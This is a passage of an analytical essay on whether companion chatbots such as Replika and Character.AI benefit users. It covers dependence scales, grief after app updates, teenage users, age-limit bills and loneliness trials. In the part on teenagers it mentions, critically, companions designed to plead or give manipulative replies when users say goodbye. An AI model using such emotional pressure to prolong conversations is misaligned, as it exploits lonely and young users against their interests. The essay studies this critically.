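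The method would work for companion apps even though the numbers don't apply to them, because any such app could offer these limits and count how many users keep them. The brief also usefully distinguishes engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to allow themselves less. If users could decide in the morning to switch off hints like Jessie's, their choice would show whether such hints are engaging or addictive.

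### Questionnaires about problematic use

Most research on dependence relies on self-reports. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) study problematic use, which means much the same as dependence in their paper. They followed up a 2024 experiment in which 89 American adults talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. After five weeks, the daily chatbot users reported more attachment, but neither group reported more dependence.

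A year later, 114 of the 149 answered a questionnaire on problematic use. The groups still didn't differ measurably. Scores were low, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4. These results are reassuring about general assistants, but the people most at risk may be missing. The original volunteers came from Prolific, and those who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition. The sample may also have included few or no users of companion apps.

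Suh and colleagues also found that problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used AI (0.44), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who said in 2024 that loneliness or escape was even a slight motive for using AI scored about half a point higher on problematic use a year later than people who did not. This evidence suggests that people's reasons for using AI are a better warning sign than how much they use it.

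The questionnaire itself probably produces some of the stronger correlation. It is based on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. Someone who uses AI to manage their feelings will therefore score higher even if it works well and does them no harm. The researchers also left out the scale's statement about having tried and failed to cut down, which would best distinguish Owen from Ruth, because another part of the survey covered loss of control. They added a statement about becoming fully absorbed, although absorption can also be a sign of enjoyment, as it is when reading a novel.

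*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists several other scales and reports that most also derive from criteria for addiction to substances, gaming or social media. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) also started from the psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder, but added material from interviews about what is distinctive in bonds with AI. The criteria include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (they feel bad without it). Someone newly in love would also score high on all three, which is a good reason to measure attachment separately from these symptoms, as Hwang and colleagues did in their survey of 303 current companion users.

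Time spent is not a simple substitute for a questionnaire. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, participants' reports of their behaviour did not match time-based measures. One person may enjoy an hour of daily use that another has tried and failed to give up. Asking current and former users directly about failed attempts to stop would test premise 3 better than either the hours or the total questionnaire score.

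### Grief when a companion changes

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature that let users flirt and "sext" with their companions. Companions that had previously played along now replied "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change and found more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health afterwards. Users mourned and wrote as if their companion's whole personality had gone. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 also angered people, but it produced less of this sense of loss.

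In a similar earlier case, a December 2020 update wiped the history that companions had built up with their users. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), which analyses posts from Replika's Reddit forum, describes users' response as grief rather than inconvenience. Losses of continuity were the smallest category of complaint, with 866 records, but the paper calls them the most painful.

Users who didn't mind the update had little reason to post about it, so these forum posts can't show what share of users grieved. De Freitas and his colleagues also asked active Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn only a pet more than their companion, which ranked above a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. But the survey left out everyone who had already quit Replika, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

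Sellers could take such grief as proof that the product was valuable, and critics could take it as proof that users were dependent on it, both with some basis. People who mourn a companion had probably found something in it that mattered to them. But their grief shows only that losing the companion is worse than keeping it. It doesn't show that having it was better than never having had it, because someone who never installed Replika had nothing to lose in 2023. If a company lets people grow attached to a companion and then changes it, the pain this causes is one of the product's harms.

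Distress at losing a companion chatbot can also be withdrawal. A smoker is miserable without cigarettes, but that doesn't show that smoking was doing any good. Seeing whether someone accepts a substitute helps to tell withdrawal from grief. A smoker whose brand disappears buys another, while a widower still wants his wife. Replika's users longed to have their old companion restored, and the longing was more common among those who had described it as a partner, which looks more like grief than withdrawal. The test is imperfect, because a replacement might feel familiar sooner than a mourner expects. When Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users chat once a week with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot, the users' perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions from the third week, so part of what people see in a companion may be what they bring to it.

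Some of the distress is evidence of neither value nor dependence. The company took away a feature that subscribers had paid for, which would annoy any customer. Users may also have felt rejected when a companion that used to flirt with them began changing the subject, and the suddenness made it worse. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found no platform that had designed an ending for such relationships, so users get no closure. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that the relationships have no natural endpoint either. Friends move away and children grow up, but a companion remains until the user leaves or the company changes it.

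A user's grief after an update doesn't show whether they were addicted to the companion or whether it was good for them, since people grieve both for good friends and for marriages that made them unhappy. Telling these apart requires knowing how the person lived before the loss and how they are a year after it, and posts from the week of an update can't show either. Usage logs don't settle the question, because someone who opened Replika every evening after the change to see whether the old companion had come back would have counted as a retained user.

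## Children and teenagers as choosers

Anyone who says that users have chosen a companion chatbot assumes that they can make the decision and know what they are deciding about, which is the argument's fourth premise. This premise holds for most adults but is much weaker for a fourteen-year-old. Until late 2025, Character.AI let teenagers hold open-ended chats with its characters, with some restrictions that adults did not have.

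### Why a minor's choice counts for less

Suppose Nadia is fourteen and talks to a character on her phone every night. If she were thirty, this would legally be her own affair. At fourteen, she can get out of most contracts she signs because she may not have understood them. But minors' choices do carry some legal weight, and more as they get older. A US federal privacy law gives special protection to the data of children under 13, and English law lets someone under 16 consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough.

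Children's choices deserve less weight partly because children misjudge their own interests more often than adults do, and partly because those choices shape the adults they become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that nobody should close off their options before they are old enough to choose among them. Nadia is still learning how to make friends, quarrel with them and make up. If the app replaces that practice, she may prefer chatbots at twenty-five because she never learned to manage friendships well. Her contentment then would be poor evidence that the app had been good for her.

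Repeated choices are normally better evidence than a single choice, because someone who has used a product a hundred times knows it well. But this depends on the person comparing the product with alternatives and being able to stop. If each visit makes the next more likely, as Allcott and colleagues found for social media, Nadia's hundred visits are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgments would be.

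Laurence Steinberg and other psychologists who study adolescence distinguish decisions made calmly from those made while excited or upset. By about sixteen, teenagers reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm and have time to think, but their self-control when they are excited or upset keeps developing into their early twenties. Picking an app on a Saturday afternoon is a calm decision, but closing it at one in the morning, when the character has just said it can't bear to be alone, is an emotional one. De Freitas and his colleagues tested manipulative replies to goodbyes only on adults, so nobody knows how much longer such a reply would keep a fourteen-year-old chatting.

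Surveys give indirect evidence about self-control. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 20% of AI users and 42% of daily users thought a month without AI would be hard. The question covered every kind of AI, including homework help, and people can find it hard to give up things that are good for them. Two thirds of teenage chatbot users would find time limits helpful, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026). Agreeing that a limit would help is easier than keeping to one, but the answer suggests that many teenagers recognize their trouble limiting their use, which is part of good judgment.

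### Knowing that it is only a program

Teenagers can generally say that a chatbot is a program, but in a Family Online Safety Institute survey, 46% of teenage chatbot users said that using one feels like talking to a human. The share was 58% among daily users and 34% among the rest. Frequent use may make chatbots seem more human, or teenagers who find them human may use them more.

People can have strong feelings without holding false beliefs, as when they cry at films without thinking the actors have died. The fourth premise depends on whether knowing the truth protects anyone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. It found that people who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. The posts came from searches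 for attachment and overuse, so they can't show how common these feelings are, and nobody verified the writers' ages.

Adults also become attached to companions they know are software, as those who mourned their Replika companions in 2023 did, but teenagers have less experience of affection to compare it with. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI told Common Sense Media that they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. A child whom nobody at home listens to may be right about that, but the feeling may also come from never having had a friend who understands them and sometimes disagrees with them.

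Younger users are also more trusting. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, found that 27% of those aged 13 and 14 largely or completely trusted what AI companions told them, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. An American Psychological Association report cited in The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* found that young people check a chatbot's information less than adults do. Few users of any age can know whether a company has trained its chatbot to keep conversations going.

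### How many teenagers use companion chatbots

Estimates of the share of American teenagers who use companion chatbots range from under a tenth to nearly three quarters. The lowest comes from a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives further results from the same survey. Outside the United States, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

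| Source | Ages | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | 13–17 | Use Character.AI | 9% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Have used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Use AI companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
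| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| Gault, on Gallup | 15–22 | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |

Campaigners and senators often quote the finding that 72% of teenagers have used a companion chatbot. Robb and Mann told respondents that ChatGPT could count as a companion if they used it as one, for example by chatting about their day or their interests. The figure includes teenagers who tried this for a single evening. Only 13% of the teenagers used a companion daily, and 9% thought of one as a friend or best friend. Pew found that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 20% of adults under 30, so teenagers are not the heaviest users of chatbots for comfort.

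Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 used Character.AI, twice the share in richer ones. ChatGPT use was more common among teenagers in richer households. Character.AI was free, and poorer teenagers may have had fewer alternatives such as clubs, lessons and outings, though the survey did not cover this.

Teenagers can use AI often without enjoying it much. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 47% of American teenagers used AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". This gap was wider than for any other kind of screen media. Many of them probably treat AI as a tool, much like a search engine. Even so, a company would be wrong to infer from weekly use that teenagers enjoy it.

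### The minors in Character.AI's accounts

In October 2025 Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said that minors made up less than 10% of its monthly users, according to the technology site Greenbot. A year later, state attorneys general counted more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, about 10% of the company's 21 million American accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

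Anand's figure is a share of the people active worldwide in a month, while the states' is a share of all American accounts, including idle ones, so their apparent agreement may not confirm either. Both probably depend on the birth dates users typed in. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that Character.AI did not verify ages and that users could easily enter a false one. A child below the minimum age could join only by lying, and one of the lawsuits against the company concerns an eleven-year-old.

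If some minors claim to be adults, the true share is larger than the declared one:

True share of minors = declared share ÷ (1 − fraction of minors who claim to be adults)

With a declared share of 10%, the true share is 15% if a third of minors lie about their age and 20% if half do. Pew's survey offers a rough check. Nine per cent of American teenagers is about 1.9 million people, close to the 2.1 million accounts. One would expect more accounts than people, because some account holders had left or signed up twice, but some who gave their true age have since turned 18. We can't tell from this comparison how many minors lied, but a true share several times the declared one seems unlikely.

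### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would lower week by week (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The company had reported average use of 80 minutes a day that summer, so at first the limit affected only heavy users. After the deadline, teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and stories with the characters.

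Character.AI's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism, which quotes the passage, points out that it never mentions the lawsuits. Character.AI was still conceding that the conversation itself might be bad for teenagers even with nothing offensive in it, a problem that better filters for sexual or violent replies would not solve.

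Many teenagers were miserable about the ban. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company gave some young "power users" several extra weeks of hour-long chats to make the change easier. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, supported the ban but worried about children who had relied on the app for years. "Losing your friend on Thanksgiving Day is not good," she said, in remarks Greenbot repeats. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, also worried about suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent.

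To enforce the ban, Character.AI introduced software that guesses a user's age from their behaviour and choice of characters. Users it flags as minors can prove they are adults with an identity document or a face scan. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, describes the enforcement as weak and reports, on anecdotal evidence, that minors still get in.

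No published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access. The nearest thing to evidence is Anand's remark that earlier restrictions in 2025 had sent minors to "other platforms, which are not as safe". He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because many apps for adults ask only for a birth date. If Nadia moves to one of them, Character.AI counts her as a lost user and the other app counts her as a new one. If she instead opens a new Character.AI account with a false age, the company counts her as an adult, and her nightly visits improve its retention figures for adults.

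The missing study of the ban's effects would have been fairly easy to do. Seventeen-year-old users lost access while eighteen-year-olds kept it, so researchers could have compared the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends before the ban and six months after. Users leaving school or lying about their age would have complicated the comparison.

### The case for letting teenagers in

A teenager with no one to confide in has more to gain from a chatbot than one with many friends. In a Common Sense Media survey of children, 45% of the AI users who at least sometimes felt lonely had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of the other AI users. A boy who wants to ask someone out can rehearse with a character and lose nothing if it goes badly. Robb and Mann found that 39% of teenagers who used companions had applied in real life the skills they practised with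 them, most often starting a conversation. Other teenagers use companions to invent characters and play out scenes, as earlier teenagers did in notebooks and on fan-fiction sites.

Robb and Mann found that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with their friends than with the companions, and only 6% spent less.

Critics object to this ease because a character who is never bored or offended is poor practice for dealing with people, who often are. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suggests that chatbots relieve distress in the moment but keep young people from learning to tolerate it. In a forthcoming study of middle schoolers in one state, she and her colleagues found that pupils who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The study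 improves on Gallup's survey by following the same pupils. Gallup found more loneliness among companion users but couldn't show which came first. The study still doesn't rule out that some children's friendships were already failing, which led them both to turn to chatbots and to become lonelier.

The evidence on both sides is thin, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. The claim that teenagers carry skills into real life, for example, rests on their own reports. Critics who want to restrict a product for adults normally have to show that it does harm, but we usually expect the makers of children's products, such as toys and car seats, to show that they are safe. No companion company has done so. That justifies strict limits on romance, pleading and late-night use. It is a weaker reason to shut out a boy who spends twenty minutes a day writing pirate stories, particularly if he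 then goes to an app with no limits.

### Age limits in law

The GUARD Act is the best-known American proposal. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it the day before Character.AI announced its ban. It would bar companies from offering minors AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). An amendment set criminal fines at $250,000 per offence and limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots. The original bill had applied them to chatbots generally.

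A typed birth date would no longer be enough to prove a user's age, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. Companies could check an identity document, or rely on information that a bank, an app store or the phone's operating system already holds. Adults would have to prove their age too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that even the narrower bill threatens privacy and free expression. The dispute over selling Character.AI's chat histories illustrates the privacy concern. The bill as introduced would have barred companies from selling age-verification data.

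Other bills rely more on parents. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed family accounts that parents manage. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, combines safety duties for companies with parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Parental control suits families who get along. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 84% of teenage users said they would accept a parent checking their chats, but the other 16% may well include some of the teenagers with the strongest reasons to want a confidant outside the family.

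None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed a wider package on children's online safety in June, but a competing Senate measure left its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). States have been adopting their own safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). California's law, for instance, allows minors to use chatbots but requires the chatbots to remind them to take breaks.

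### Adults in crisis

The fourth premise can fail for adults too. Someone in a psychotic episode may believe a character is a real woman the company is holding prisoner, and return every night to comfort her. Those visits show how strong the delusion is, but they aren't evidence that the conversations help, because the person doesn't know what they are choosing. In a suicidal crisis, a person may know what a chatbot is and still be unable to think past the next hour. They may prefer it to a doctor or a friend because it won't make them do anything, which could comfort them or delay help they need.

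Such users are a small minority but a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* reports this figure, citing the Guardian. That was between one and two in every thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million. The share could be higher on apps that attract lonely people.

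It would be a mistake to discount every adult's choice on their account. English law presumes that an adult can make a decision until there is evidence to the contrary, and it judges each decision separately, so a person may be unable to choose well during an episode but able to a month later. The presumption doesn't require perfect self-control. More than half of Character.AI's American web visitors in autumn 2025 were aged 18 to 24, according to Jones, and many of them were presumably no better at closing the app than they had been at seventeen. As adults, they still had the right to decide for themselves and to be believed, at least provisionally, about what was good for them. Similarly, an adult with depression who talks to a companion at night is probably the best person to ask whether it helps, unless the illness has badly distorted their judgment.

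## What trials and surveys find about users' well-being

Many adults say that a companion chatbot helps them. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. In their written answers, 63% described at least one benefit, such as having someone to talk to who wouldn't judge them. Nearly a quarter said they had changed how they think or act, for instance by handling stress better in a relationship. Thirty students, or 3%, wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

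Those thirty answers are hard to dismiss, and more students might have said the same if the survey had raised the subject. But nobody knows what would have happened to the thirty without Replika, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) warns that people's recollections can be inaccurate and miss long-term effects. The survey also left out anyone who stopped using the app within a month, and Maples and colleagues caution that the students who answered may not be typical. Replika was a different product when they collected their data in late 2021. Some of its replies came from a library of phrases that clinical psychologists had helped write, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line.

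In the same survey, 90% of the students were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier American studies. This difference doesn't show that Replika makes people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to install it. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that a fifth of them start using a companion app, along with one in twenty of the others. That makes 95 users, of whom 60 (63%) are lonely, compared with 27% of non-users, before the app has had any effect. If a quarter of the lonely users then stop being lonely because of the app, 47% of users are still lonely. A survey would find users much lonelier than non-users, even though the app had only reduced loneliness.

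Loneliness can lead people to use companion chatbots, but a survey can make it look as if the chatbots made them lonely. Researchers call this problem reverse causation. It affects *The Rise of AI Companions* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI (the Elon University report has the same title). The 12% who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used it mainly for entertainment or other reasons. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use it for companionship. Zhang's team concedes that low well-being may lead people to seek a companion. Stanford HAI publicises the survey in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), but asking people once can't show that their loneliness or well-being got worse.

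In the same survey, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, after the researchers controlled for whether they came for companionship. But the measure of intensity partly reflects enthusiasm, because it includes feeling proud of using chatbots. When the researchers instead analysed chat histories that 237 users had donated, the link between intensity and well-being disappeared. Users' number of close friends and relatives predicted their well-being about twice as strongly as their intensity of use did.

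### Relief after a conversation

A randomized trial avoids reverse causation by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to something else, so lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran several such experiments with a companion they had built and named Jessie, the name De Freitas also used in the experiments on goodbyes. In one experiment, American online workers spent fifteen minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100.

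| Activity for fifteen minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. However, the groups were small and started at different levels of loneliness. The second row includes only the 37% who believed the deception, so that group was no longer random. YouTube's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, which is a weak basis for ranking it below the chatbot.

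Larger experiments support the main result. Among 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after fifteen minutes with Jessie and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that showed no emotion. It didn't change with a chatbot limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants also rated how heard they felt on a 100-point scale, giving Jessie 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In another experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had affected their answers. Loneliness averaged 26 among Jessie's users and 37 among users of the limited chatbot.

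De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a short daily survey. Loneliness fell during every day's conversation, by 6 points on average. But it also fell over the week in the control group, somewhat faster than in the chatbot group. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before its conversations, while the control group averaged between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the paper's text gives figures. So there is no sign that talking to Jessie one day made people less lonely at the start of the next. In a later review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute and says it doesn't build up from one session to the next.

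The idea for these experiments came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said that the app reduces loneliness. The paper also treats popularity as a sign of benefit, saying that the large number of people using caring companions "suggests that consumers are gaining social benefits from these apps". The experiments are much better evidence than the number of users because they compare Jessie with something else.

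### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games, such as Wordle and Connections, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants had to send time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

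After three weeks, the two groups did not differ measurably in loneliness or in social health (based on questions about friendship, family and belonging). Nor did they differ in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The Replika group did feel a greater need for company and support after one week and after two, scoring about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 against about 1.5 for the players, but the gap had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this need as a desire to connect with other people, but participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now", which could also describe wanting Replika's company.

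People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score measurably better on a fuller set of questions about their social health. The 31 participants the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable reported no greater effects than the rest.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the word-game players, 62% had kept playing after the trial, while only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. By the time of the survey, 26 players and six Replika users were still going. The trial had found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health, so continued use was not a guide to how well the products served people on these measures. The games may have had other benefits that the researchers didn't measure, such as the pleasure of solving a puzzle.

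The trial could easily have missed a smaller lasting effect of Replika on loneliness, good or bad. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That threshold is slightly above the gap of 0.40 that De Freitas and colleagues found between Jessie and the limited chatbot right after a conversation. The trial's researchers had also asked participants, for security, not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which excluded much of what people confide in companions.

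The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* states that the team registered the study in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick a flattering result.

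Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing their sentence. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that the students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

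De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Texting a fellow student can also lead to a friendship on campus, which may be the main reason it works. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, adds that students have plenty of people to meet, and that a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

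When the Canadian trial ended, the students who had texted a peer were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used Sam and then those who had written in a journal. Texting a peer had also helped students the most, so this result is consistent with the sellers' argument.

In a six-week trial that De Freitas describes in his review, students who received a companion designed for wellness became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. This is the best evidence so far of a benefit that lasts beyond the conversation. But the students who received nothing also missed the attention and hope of improvement that come with taking part, and an app built for wellness has different aims from Character.AI or Chai.

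### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

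Every participant used ChatGPT, so the random assignment can only compare kinds of conversation. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04. The analysis also adjusts for how long each person used ChatGPT, which the assignment affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, so comparing people who spent the same time partly undoes the randomization.

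Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign anyone to spend more time, so this is only a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened during the month. For example, someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might become lonelier and also talk more to ChatGPT, without either change causing the other.

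Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes. The trial's heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, compared with the two hours reported for Character.AI. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared warm and cold chatbots, found no detectable effect of warmth on social or emotional health.

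### Whether loneliness comes before use or after it

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of the four surveys, 979 answered all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

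In one survey, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second result depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, weak connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted weaker connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

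Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also followed Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed 1,182 American adults at the start and 439 at the end, 108 of whom had stopped using Character.AI, so the results don't depend only on people who kept using it.

The most intensive users of Character.AI at the start were the most likely to be using it a year later. Using it for companionship made no measurable difference to whether they stayed. Those who kept up more intensive use had slightly lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers allowed for well-being at the start. The sellers' argument implies the opposite. But the link is very weak. Starting one standard deviation above average in intensity was associated, through continued intensive use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. That would be about a twentieth of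 a point on the survey's life satisfaction question, where the average answer was between 4 and 5.

Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between heavier use and lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots replacing human company. But they measured time with other people only in the final survey, along with chatbot use, so the data fit equally well with people turning to chatbots because they already spent less time with others.

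Nearly two thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Heavier users and people who were happier at the start were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully make up for the missing answers.

### Why the results differ

The trials that measured loneliness seem to disagree until one looks at when they asked and what they compared the companion with.

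| Trial | Companion compared with | When people rated their loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A chatbot for sums and grammar | Right after one conversation | Less lonely |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A short daily survey | Right after each conversation, for a week | Less lonely on most days |
| UBC | A one-sentence journal | After two weeks | No difference |
| UBC | Texting a fellow student | After two weeks | Lonelier than those who texted |
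| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | At intervals over three weeks | No difference |
| Six-week trial described by De Freitas | Nothing | Over six weeks | Less lonely |

Users can feel less lonely after a conversation with a companion chatbot and still show no change after a month. Suppose a user's loneliness score is 37 every evening before a conversation, drops to 31 afterward and returns to 37 two hours later. Researchers who measure loneliness right after the conversation will find a 6-point benefit, whether on the first day or the hundredth, but they will find none if they measure it the next afternoon. Averaged over the day, the user's loneliness falls by half a point. A hedonist would count the two hours of relief as a real benefit, and most people value painkillers for the same reason, but the user's loneliness returns to its earlier level each time.

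The studies also measured loneliness differently. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt at that moment, while Guingrich and Graziano used a longer questionnaire about how often people feel left out or have nobody to turn to. A pleasant chat can easily change how lonely someone feels at that moment, but answers to the questionnaire depend mostly on who is in a person's life. Mood can also improve without loneliness falling, as it did when Sam's users chatted with it.

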